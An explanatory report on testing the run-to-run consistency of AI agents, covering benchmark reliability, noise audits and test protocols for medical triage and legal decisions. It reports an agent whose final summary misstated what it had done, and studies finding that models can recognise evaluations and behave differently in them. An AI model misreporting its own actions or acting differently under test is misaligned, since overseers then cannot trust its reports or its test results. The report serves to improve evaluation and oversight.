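Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the systems it tests, using a coefficient that works like the ICC:

reliability = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + error variance)

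Rankings of complete agents (a model plus its surrounding software) had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone, because some models do better with one set of software than with another. Adding more similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

The reason is the same as with the single judge. Suppose the match between model and software varies as much as the models do, and a benchmark uses two sets of software. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of its model ranking is at most 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or 0.67. An employer choosing between finished hiring agents can rely on rankings of complete agents, but should repeat the test after changing the software around the model.

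One agent may beat another in every test even if both often reverse their decisions, so a reliable ranking doesn't mean that the agents are consistent. Hardy and colleagues rarely had repeated runs of the same model, software and task, so they couldn't separate run-to-run variability from the other remaining variation.

Reliability also depends on what the test compares. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) counted the brands that models recommend. With five runs each, reliability was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five wordings of one question. The 250 questions led to very different numbers of brands, so variation between runs mattered little by comparison.

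Żatuchin recommends using a pilot to estimate the variance within and between cases, then setting the number of runs to four times the within-case variance divided by the between-case variance, which brings reliability to 0.80. For the five wordings, the estimated reliability of 0.27 implies about 54 runs. But the 95% interval is 0 to 0.52, so 19 runs might be enough, or no number might be. The paper's first version gave fixed run counts, which Żatuchin withdrew because they came from synthetic data. The work supports running a pilot better than it supports any particular number, because all the data concern brand recommendations and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method.

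Even a very large test can leave reliability uncertain. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with the models run directly and inside three kinds of surrounding software. The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Despite the many responses, six models and four benchmarks are too few to show how much models and benchmarks differ in general. Gringras concludes that deployment decisions shouldn't rest on a single combined score.

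### NIST's draft guidance and the use of a pilot

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft recognises that results vary with the randomness of a model's output and the choice of test items, and that it treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and use five per task in their own work.

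Requiring repeated runs is reasonable, since a test with one run per case can't measure consistency. Five runs per case are enough for a fair estimate of average disagreement if the test has many cases, but too few to show that an agent decides a particular case consistently. No single number of runs would suit every agent.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use, then using a D-study to choose the numbers of cases, wordings and runs. The paper treats this method as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule because the results depend on the wordings and judges in the pilot. A pilot with too few cases can also give misleading estimates of how much variance comes from each source. The tester should recalculate the required numbers at the high and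 low ends of the pilot's estimates, and plan for the larger test if a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

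## Why inconsistency goes unnoticed

Running an agent repeatedly on the same case reveals inconsistency, but users rarely do this. A triage patient or job applicant gets one decision and can't tell what another run would have decided. Suppose two runs of an agent on the same case disagree 10% of the time. A hospital that runs it once on each of 10,000 patients will see none of these disagreements in its records.

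Real cases also seldom repeat exactly. Two patients with chest pain will differ in age, history or the wording of their notes. A doctor who notices that the agent treated them differently can usually find a detail that might explain the difference.

People who doubt an answer and ask again often do so in the same conversation. The model then generates its second answer from text that includes the first, so the two answers aren't independent.

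Most people who see a single answer accept it. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then showed each person one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers, some naming the United Kingdom (the correct answer) and others Germany. Of the 15 people who saw one passage and had first given a different answer, 14 switched to the passage's answer, including all three who had been right.

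A tester can find hidden reversals by drawing perhaps 200 real cases from the records and running each one twice from a fresh start, in a copy of the system so that the agent can't alter live data. If the agent reverses its decision in 10% of pairs, the tester will see about 20 reversals. Comparing one new run with the original decision takes half as many runs, but a difference might come from a change to the model or its data since the original run.

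### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases twice and gets 80% right each time, which means 200 errors per run. The number of cases on which the two runs disagree is

disagreements = errors in run 1 + errors in run 2 − 2 × cases wrong in both

| Cases wrong in both runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0 |
| 40 | 320 |
| 0 | 400 |

The middle row shows what to expect if the agent has an 80% chance of being right on every case in every run. About 320 decisions would change between the two runs, but the accuracy scores would usually fall within 3.5 percentage points of each other. A larger test makes the average even steadier, so it can make an erratic agent look more dependable.

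Inconsistency can also be invisible in the figures that managers monitor. A triage agent might rate 30% of patients urgent every week, but it might pick a completely different 30% if run again on the same patients. Equal selection rates for two groups of job applicants can hide arbitrary decisions about individuals.

Most agent evaluations still focus on the average success rate, which hides changes in individual decisions when they cancel out. To detect these changes, a tester has to save the decision on every case and count how many changed in each direction. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the average also treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures.

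### Convincing reasons for opposite answers

An agent usually gives reasons for its answer, and the reasons for a wrong answer can be as persuasive as those for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write one explanation supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions. They then showed 308 people a selection of the answers, with or without the explanations.

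On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the justification at 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised the share who agreed with a correct answer from 67% to 78%, and the share who agreed with a wrong answer from 78% to 83%. It also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for correct answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

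Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. A doctor reading about a familiar condition should do better, but expertise helps less when opposite answers are both defensible, as can happen in legal analysis.

Links to sources helped somewhat. With both an explanation and links, participants rated the justification at 5.99 for correct answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. But they opened a link only about a quarter of the times they could.

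An agent's account of its own actions can also be wrong. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim and enter a bill dated 20 March 2026. At step 124 of 210, it noted that the bill was dated 19 March and planned to correct it. It never checked whether the correction had worked, and its final summary gave the date as 20 March even though the bill still had the wrong date.

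A reviewer should therefore compare the decisions from two runs before reading the reasons for either. When the agent takes actions, the reviewer should check the records it changed instead of relying on its summary.

### How people react to contradictions

People who see conflicting answers become more cautious. In the Nobel experiment, 54 of the 57 people whose first answer differed from a single or unanimous AI answer switched to it. When three AI passages conflicted, only 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. Participants who saw conflicting passages also rated the AI as less capable. Lee and colleagues found that conflict improved comprehension among people who read two passages but had no significant effect among those who read three. The experiment used one question, and some of these groups were small.

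Contradictions within one answer have a similar effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that 604 participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of answers that contradicted themselves. Each question had only two options, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed would agree with it half the time. The 62% therefore doesn't mean that most people trusted the contradictory answers. Half of the answers in the study contained a contradiction, which may have made participants more alert than ordinary users.

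Kim and colleagues found a smaller drop in agreement when the AI was wrong. People gave the AI's wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. In one contradictory explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half.

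Some people don't see differences between answers as a bad sign. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to it. They found no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss one. In interviews, one participant said, "If it's a single one, I'm more inclined to trust it". Another took the variety of answers as evidence of wide knowledge, and a third found it lifelike.

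Participants also tended to treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, which can mislead them. One question was a logic puzzle that asked which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper began by naming Keira.

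An organisation can't rely on user complaints to reveal inconsistency, because most users never see a second answer and some of those who do will explain the difference away.

### The belief that software repeats itself

People are used to calculators and databases returning the same result every time, and some expect the same of language models. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, some participants thought that the assistant was "programmed with a database or information". In interviews by Swoopes and colleagues, one participant concluded from ten matching answers that the model might be drawing on a reliable database. Another was surprised at how often the answers to the logic puzzle differed, even though most of the participants were studying computer science. These comments show that the belief exists, but not how common it is.

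Even with the temperature set to zero, Horace He got varying results from identical requests, and Bjarnason and colleagues got them from coding runs. More technical users may miss this variation because they assume that a temperature of zero makes a model deterministic.

The simplest test is to send the same case to the live service 20 times with its normal settings, spread over busy and quiet hours because server load can change the output. A single reversal shows that the agent doesn't always decide the case the same way. If all 20 decisions match, the agent could still decide that case differently in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

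### Stored answers and favourable runs

Some services store answers and return the stored copy when the same question comes in again. A demonstration that repeats a question will look perfectly consistent, although the agent ran only once. Some services also match similar questions, so a reworded case gets the old answer too. A contrast variant, which changes the facts so that they call for a different decision, can expose this because the service may still return the old one.

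A tester should turn off the reuse of stored answers and check the logs to confirm that each answer came from a separate run. Prompt caching, which many model providers offer, saves the work of processing the input, but the model still generates a new answer each time.

Showing only a successful run also makes an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent succeeds half the time, someone who runs it three times and shows the best run will have a success to show 87.5% of the time.

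SaaS-Bench shows how much depends on the choice of run. Its scores are the weighted share of checks that a finished task passes. On the expense-claim task, four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | not reported | not reported | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
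| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Opus and Qwen have the same best score, but Shi and colleagues argue that equal best scores can hide very different reliability. Qwen's later runs show that its best score is not dependable. But Opus has only one reported run on this task, so its scores might vary just as much.

Someone who saw only the first run would think Qwen far better than Gemini, while someone who saw only the third would think the opposite. Doubao got the same poor score every time.

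Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied almost as widely on another task, a staff grievance, with scores of 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. The software started in the same state before each run, so leftover data can't explain the difference. Shi and colleagues attribute it to small early choices, such as which application to open first, that can use up the steps an agent needs later.

The researchers picked these two tasks as illustrations, so the spreads may be larger than usual. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three runs instead of one raised the scores of four models by about 8 percentage points. A buyer can guard against selective reporting by fixing the number of runs in advance, supplying the cases and asking for every result.

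### Changes to the model and recognised tests

When a provider updates a model without telling users, they may not notice, because the same case seldom comes up twice and they may have no earlier decision to compare with the new one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%.

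An organisation can detect such changes by running a fixed set of cases several times each week. If decisions differ more between weeks than between runs in the same week, the system has probably changed.

An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use well above chance. Testers should therefore use real cases in their usual format where possible.

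### Noise audits of human experts

Human institutions overlook inconsistency for some of the same reasons. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. They measure it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently.

In one of their audits, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same customers. The audit measured the difference between two underwriters' premiums as a percentage of their average. Executives expected a difference of about 10%, but the median was 55%. If one underwriter quoted $9,500, for example, another might quote $16,700. Nobody had noticed because each customer normally got a quote from only one underwriter.

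Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into several kinds. Level noise comes from differences in how strict people are on average, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another across all cases. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases. Two judges might be equally strict overall, but one harsher on theft and the other on fraud. Occasion noise occurs when one person judges the same case differently at different times, perhaps because of mood or tiredness.

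Total noise, measured as a standard deviation, combines these as follows:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The book applies the first formula to a study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7 years. Level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, which gives total noise of about 3.4 years (√(2.4² + 2.4²)). The study couldn't separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise because no judge sentenced the same offender more than once.

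### Where the comparison with agents fails

For an agent, occasion noise corresponds to run-to-run variability. Stable pattern noise resembles case-to-case inconsistency, because in both, an irrelevant detail can affect the decision the same way every time. Level noise arises when an organisation uses several agents and some are stricter than others.

If one agent replaces all the underwriters, the level noise disappears, but the agent may still be too strict. That would affect every customer, not only those who would have had a strict underwriter, so less noise is not necessarily an improvement. An update can also change how the agent treats every customer overnight, which is unlikely to happen with a whole department of underwriters.

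Averaging several independent underwriters' quotes reduces all three kinds of noise, because one person's strictness or quirks partly offset another's, but averaging several runs of one agent reduces only the run-to-run variability. If the agent overcharges whenever a customer's form mentions a certain hobby, it will do so in every run, and the average will still be too high.

Occasion noise is much easier to measure in agents than in people, because an agent that starts each run afresh doesn't remember its earlier answers. A tester can run it on the same file a hundred times in an afternoon, whereas an underwriter who sees the same file twice may remember the first quote and repeat it.

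## A test protocol for medicine

This protocol tests a triage agent, which takes a patient's account of a problem and picks one of four ordered levels of care: self-care, a routine visit, an urgent visit or emergency care. The same steps would work for the many other medical decisions with a few ordered options, such as how soon to repeat a scan.

Before the test, the tester defines each level by what the patient should do, for example "see a clinician today" for an urgent visit. The levels should match the local health service. The British trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used five levels, because it separated going to a hospital's emergency department from calling an ambulance.

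The protocol needs a rule for coding conditional advice. For example, an agent may tell a patient to rest at home but call an ambulance if she struggles to breathe. Xiao, Liao and colleagues coded such answers by the symptoms the patient had described (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). If she is breathing normally, the answer is coded as self-care.

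### Weighting disagreements by harm

A switch between self-care and a routine visit usually does little damage, but a switch between self-care and emergency care could cost a life. Pairwise agreement treats both as one reversal. The tester therefore also gives each possible disagreement a weight from 0 to 1, as in this example:

| | Self-care | Routine | Urgent | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
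| Self-care | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Routine | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Urgent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Emergency | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

harm-weighted disagreement = sum of the weights of all pairs of runs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose two agents each see the same patient ten times, which gives 45 pairs of decisions per agent. Agent A chooses "emergency" five times and "urgent" five times. Agent B chooses "emergency" eight times and "self-care" twice.

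| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree | 25 of 45 (56%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| Harm-weighted disagreement | 0.22 | 0.36 |

A reverses its decision more often, but B's reversals are more dangerous. The tester should report both figures, because readers need the table of weights to interpret the weighted one.

Clinicians should set the weights before anyone sees the results. A common shortcut is to weight each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two decisions, but this gives a disagreement between "self-care" and "routine" the same weight as one between "urgent" and "emergency".

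An agent that sends every heart attack patient home would score 0 on harm-weighted disagreement, the best possible score. The tester therefore counts unsafe answers separately, by comparing each run with the level of care that clinicians chose. The tester can reasonably count an answer as unsafe if it recommends less than emergency care for a patient who needs it, or care two or more levels too low for anyone else. Some answers recommend the right level but are still dangerous. Xiao and colleagues also counted unsafe advice about medicines or oxygen, and false reassurance about warning signs.

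### Choosing the cases with clinicians

The design here uses 200 base cases, 50 at each level, and builds a case family of five versions from each.

| Version | Example | Correct level |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A 25-year-old has had a sore throat and a runny nose for two days | Self-care |
| Neutral: wording | She writes informally, with typing errors | Self-care |
| Neutral: order | She mentions the runny nose first | Self-care |
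| Neutral: personal detail | She adds that she works in a shop | Self-care |
| Contrast | She adds that she is struggling to breathe | Emergency |

A test set needs enough emergency cases because a reversal does the most harm in an emergency. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested OpenAI models in May 2025 and February 2026, running each case ten times. Only two of its cases were emergencies, too few to show how a model handles emergencies in general.

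Clinicians have to confirm which changes to a case are neutral, and they can find candidates by labelling each sentence. In *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), 36 physician trainees marked sentences as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. The researchers tested models including GPT-4o, and most became more accurate without the slightly relevant and irrelevant sentences. For a consistency test, only the irrelevant sentences are safe to remove, since a slightly relevant one might help rule out a disease. More experienced clinicians would also be better judges of relevance, since the trainees gave the right answer in only 2,918 of 6,224 attempts. The researchers discarded the labels from the incorrect attempts.

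The style of a patient's message alone can change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, became about 7 to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home.

Labels for social groups are another useful kind of variant. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, with and without such labels. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income. Clinicians have to approve each label, because some can justify a different decision. Homelessness, for instance, may make it unsafe to send a patient away to rest.

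The protocol should also test whether the order of the options affects an agent's choice. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked agents built on Qwen3.5 models to choose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The choices depended largely on which plan came first. Only two of six combinations of model and role gave evidence that the plans' waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choice. A triage form should therefore vary the order of its four levels between runs, with the same mix of orders for every version.

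Some irrelevant changes have no visible effect. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave descriptions of people with conditions such as autism to 35 clinicians and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Moving the negative details to the beginning had no significant effect on either group's judgements. The study used ten base cases, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

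### What 10,000 runs can detect

Ten runs of each version make 200 × 5 × 10, or 10,000 runs. This design measures averages well and rare failures badly.

| What the tester wants to know | What the design can do |
|---|---|
| How often two runs disagree, on average | Gives a 95% interval of about ±2 percentage points |
| Whether one kind of neutral change shifts decisions, on average | Has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4 points |
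| Whether one version of a case has a 10% chance of unsafe advice | Misses it 35% of the time |
| Whether one version of a case has a 2% chance of unsafe advice | Misses it 82% of the time |

The first row assumes that the disagreement rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 15 points. The second assumes that the agent makes its usual decision in about 90% of runs and that the effect of the change also varies by 15 points between families.

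The protocol's biggest gap is its coverage of rare kinds of patient. Even if the 50 base emergencies are a random sample and the agent handles them all safely in every run, it could fail every time on up to 5.8% of emergencies, at 95% confidence. Lowering this figure would require testing more emergencies rather than repeating the same 50.

The hospital should also adjust the results to its real mix of patients. Suppose the agent gives unsafe advice in 8% of emergencies and 1% of other cases. In the test, where a quarter of the cases are emergencies, the overall rate is 2.75%. If only 5% of the hospital's patients are emergencies, the overall rate there would be 1.35%. The hospital should also report the emergency rate separately, because the overall rate can be low even when the emergency rate is high.

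After the first 10,000 runs, the tester can add runs for the cases whose answers disagreed, but some cases with ten safe answers also merit more runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to rank such cases using their early results and what they have in common with other cases.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. The tester makes the model more likely to fail, then adjusts the estimate to account for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method for harmful outputs, but its version requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

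### Why rare unsafe answers matter

An agent that gives safe advice in 98% of consultations may sound reliable. But over 50 independent consultations, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

A clinic with 50 patients a day would therefore expect unsafe advice on about two days out of three.

The 2% average could mean that the danger is spread over all patients or concentrated in a few, and worst-of-k scores help to distinguish these. The tester runs each case k times, keeps the worst answer, and averages the scores over all cases. With safe/unsafe grading, the result is the share of cases with at least one unsafe answer in k runs. The tester can calculate this share with the pass@k formula by counting unsafe answers instead of correct ones.

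Three agents with the same 2% average can have very different worst-of-10 scores:

| Where the unsafe answers occur | Average | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% |
| A tenth of cases have a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 9% |
| One case in 50 is always unsafe, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

A low worst-of-10 score can mean that the same patients would get unsafe advice every time, as it does for the third agent. The tester should therefore print the average and worst-of-10 scores side by side and list the cases with the most unsafe answers.

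Serious errors seem to cluster on certain questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the same questions. Without reference material, the average rate of high-risk errors was 12.0% per question, but on each of the 15 worst questions, more than half the models made one. Giving the models accurate evidence reduced the average to 2.6%. These figures compare different models rather than runs of one model, but they suggest that some cases are dangerous for many agents and belong in every test.

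OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, in 2025 and reported worst-of-k scores on a graded scale. Human experts wrote the scoring criteria, and a model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets them. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rescored identical answers to 500 HealthBench cases with different judges and found the results unstable. This instability matters more for worst-of-k scores, because if the judge wrongly gives one answer a low score, that can become the score for the whole case. Clinicians should check every answer that the judge marks as unsafe and a sample of those it marks as safe.

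### Testing full conversations

A written case gives the agent all the facts at once, but a real patient may leave some out. Bean and colleagues measured the difference in a randomised trial of 1,298 people from August to October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each of ten scenarios. Participants played the patient and either talked to one of the models or used any other source they liked.

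Given the full scenario, the models chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average. People who consulted them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

Replacing the people with simulated patients would have made the models look far more predictable. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient ten times in each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of these, the simulated patient chose the right level either all ten times or never. Its results only weakly predicted those of real people. A hospital can use simulated patients to find faults cheaply, but it needs real people to estimate how consistent the agent's advice will be.

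Real conversations also make it harder to tell what caused a difference. In the trial's best-known example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributed this to slight differences in wording and quoted Bean as saying "very, very small words make very big differences".

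But only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the two messages differed in a medically relevant way. The wrong advice was still dangerous, because the other symptoms can indicate meningitis. Each message also got only one answer, so some of the difference between the answers could be chance.

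A tester can separate these causes by replaying each person's opening message ten times, each to a fresh copy of the agent. Differences between replays are run-to-run variability. Clinicians then judge each message without seeing the agent's replies, and if they give two messages the same level, the tester can treat those messages as neutral variants. A first test could use 20 of the base cases with 30 people each, which would give 600 conversations, as many as Bean and colleagues collected for each model.

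OpenAI responded to the trial by saying it had retired the tested model. Its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, according to company data reported by CNA. Those questions might supply some of the missing information, but they also give conversations another way to diverge, so newer models need the same test.

### Agents that place orders

When a medical agent orders tests, prescribes medicines or refers patients, the tester compares the orders themselves, because a pass-or-fail score can hide large differences. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 50 tasks in a simulated records system, five times each at two temperatures.

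At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. The code, value or dose differed on 28 tasks, and on 26 the model placed an order in some runs but not in others. Whether or not a task called for an order, the correct action was the same in every run, so at least one run was wrong on each of those 26 tasks. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing grade even though the orders differed.

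These rates are weak evidence about current leading models. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at that setting, and Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such differences exist and can fail to show up in the score. Their comparison method is more widely useful. They count two orders as different if the medicine, value, dose or destination differs, and they report missing orders separately because nothing in the record draws attention to them.

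The benchmark also returned success messages for the agent's orders without sending them to the records system, which would have rejected some of them. A hospital should therefore test the agent on a working copy of its own records system.

### What repeated runs of 2026 models show

Xiao and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on current chatbots. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. A third of the questions described emergencies. Each chatbot got every question twice, in separate conversations. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

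| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, first round | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Acceptable answers, second round | 86.7% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Questions where the patient might act differently on the second answer | 9 (6.0%) | 16 (10.7%) | 23 (15.3%) |
| Questions with a major change in urgency | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Emergencies rated too low, first round | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

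A change in advice counted as major if it moved at least two levels on a five-level scale or switched between emergency care and home or routine care. The share of acceptable answers fell by only one or two percentage points between rounds, but the advice changed meaningfully on 6 to 15% of questions. ChatGPT-5.5 was the most accurate and most consistent, but it rated 8% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

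The rounds were several days apart, and the researchers couldn't see the settings or tell whether a company had updated its model in between. Some of the differences may therefore come from these updates.

The type of question also affects the result. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. The models gave consistent answers 93 to 95% of the time on questions with a single correct choice, and 72 to 84% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

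Results from older studies vary even more. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of cancer studies, cites one in which 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. The two studies covered different cancers, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

Agreement between runs can also help a hospital decide which diagnoses need a human check. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* ran medical agents several times on each case and kept only the cases where the answers were very similar. With three runs, it kept 51.7% of cases, and seven of those diagnoses were wrong. With ten runs, it kept 46.3%, and one was wrong. The similarity cut-off depended heavily on the software used to measure similarity, so a hospital would have to set its own.

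### Comparing the agent with clinicians

A 5% reversal rate is hard to judge without knowing how often clinicians reverse their own decisions. For comparison, the tester could ask 20 clinicians to judge the same 50 cases twice, at least several weeks apart, which gives 1,000 pairs of decisions. Clinicians who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, so the tester should shuffle the cases, mix them with others and change names and other trivial details.

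The tester then calculates the same scores for the clinicians as for the agent, on the same cases and with the same harm weights. There are two comparisons to make:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| One clinician's two decisions on a case | Whether the agent is steadier than an individual clinician |
| Two clinicians' decisions on the same case | Whether a patient's advice would depend less on luck with the agent |

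The second comparison often matters more to patients, who may see a different clinician on another day. An agent could easily do better on it than on the first, because clinicians disagree with one another as well as with their own earlier decisions. But better consistency doesn't make up for giving more unsafe answers than the clinicians do.

Few studies collect these data. Wodziński and colleagues ran each model three times on every version of a case, but they didn't ask the human experts to repeat their judgements. Their study therefore can't show whether the models or the experts were more consistent when judging the same case again.

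### Reporting the test

Medical device regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the conditions stay the same. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions such as the site, operator or equipment change.

The tester measures a triage agent's repeatability by running it ten times with the same model version and settings. To measure reproducibility, the tester repeats the test at another site, on another server or through another hospital's software. An agent can be repeatable without being reproducible. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Franc and colleagues that measured both properties in a commercial model assigning emergency triage levels.

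Two checklists published in 2025 cover what researchers should report about such tests. TRIPOD-LLM, for medical research with language models, lists the model version and settings such as temperature and random seed. CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, lists the dates of the queries, whether each query began a new chat, and any assessment of whether the answers were reproducible. A study can follow both checklists and still run each case only once, so a hospital has to specify the number of runs itself.

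Some of these details are unavailable for consumer chatbots. Xiao and colleagues could record only the model name on the screen and the date, because the companies do not reveal the temperature or the exact version. A hospital that buys a triage agent should have a contract that requires the supplier to disclose the version and settings and to give notice of any change, so that the hospital can repeat the test before patients use the new version.

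## A test protocol for law

Competent judges often disagree about contested cases, so if an agent finds for the tenant in one run and the landlord in the next, neither answer has to be a mistake. But courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and a litigant who loses because of an unlucky run has a fair complaint even if both results are defensible. Human judges are not allowed to leave close cases to chance either. The Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull after he tossed a coin to resolve a child custody case.

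The protocol separates settled questions from contested ones. Competent lawyers agree on the answer to a settled question, such as whether someone filed an appeal in time, so if the agent's answer changes between runs, at least one run was wrong. Lawyers disagree about contested questions, and a changed answer there means that the winning side depended on chance.

### Twenty runs of 500 split decisions

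The main evidence on contested questions comes from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). The paper uses 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge dissented. It excludes very short and very long decisions, as well as disputes that depend on the law of a single state.

OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each question included an instruction to think step by step about which party should win.

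Three models answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. A question counted as unstable if the 20 verdicts included at least one for each party.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% |

These shares are higher than the chance that a second run reverses the first. A question counts as unstable if just one of its 20 verdicts differs from the rest, although only 10% of the pairs of runs then disagree. In an even split, 53% of pairs disagree. The average share of disagreeing pairs over all 500 questions must therefore be between 1% and 6% for Claude, 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and 5% and 27% for Gemini. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many questions with nearly unanimous verdicts, so their averages are probably well below the upper limits.

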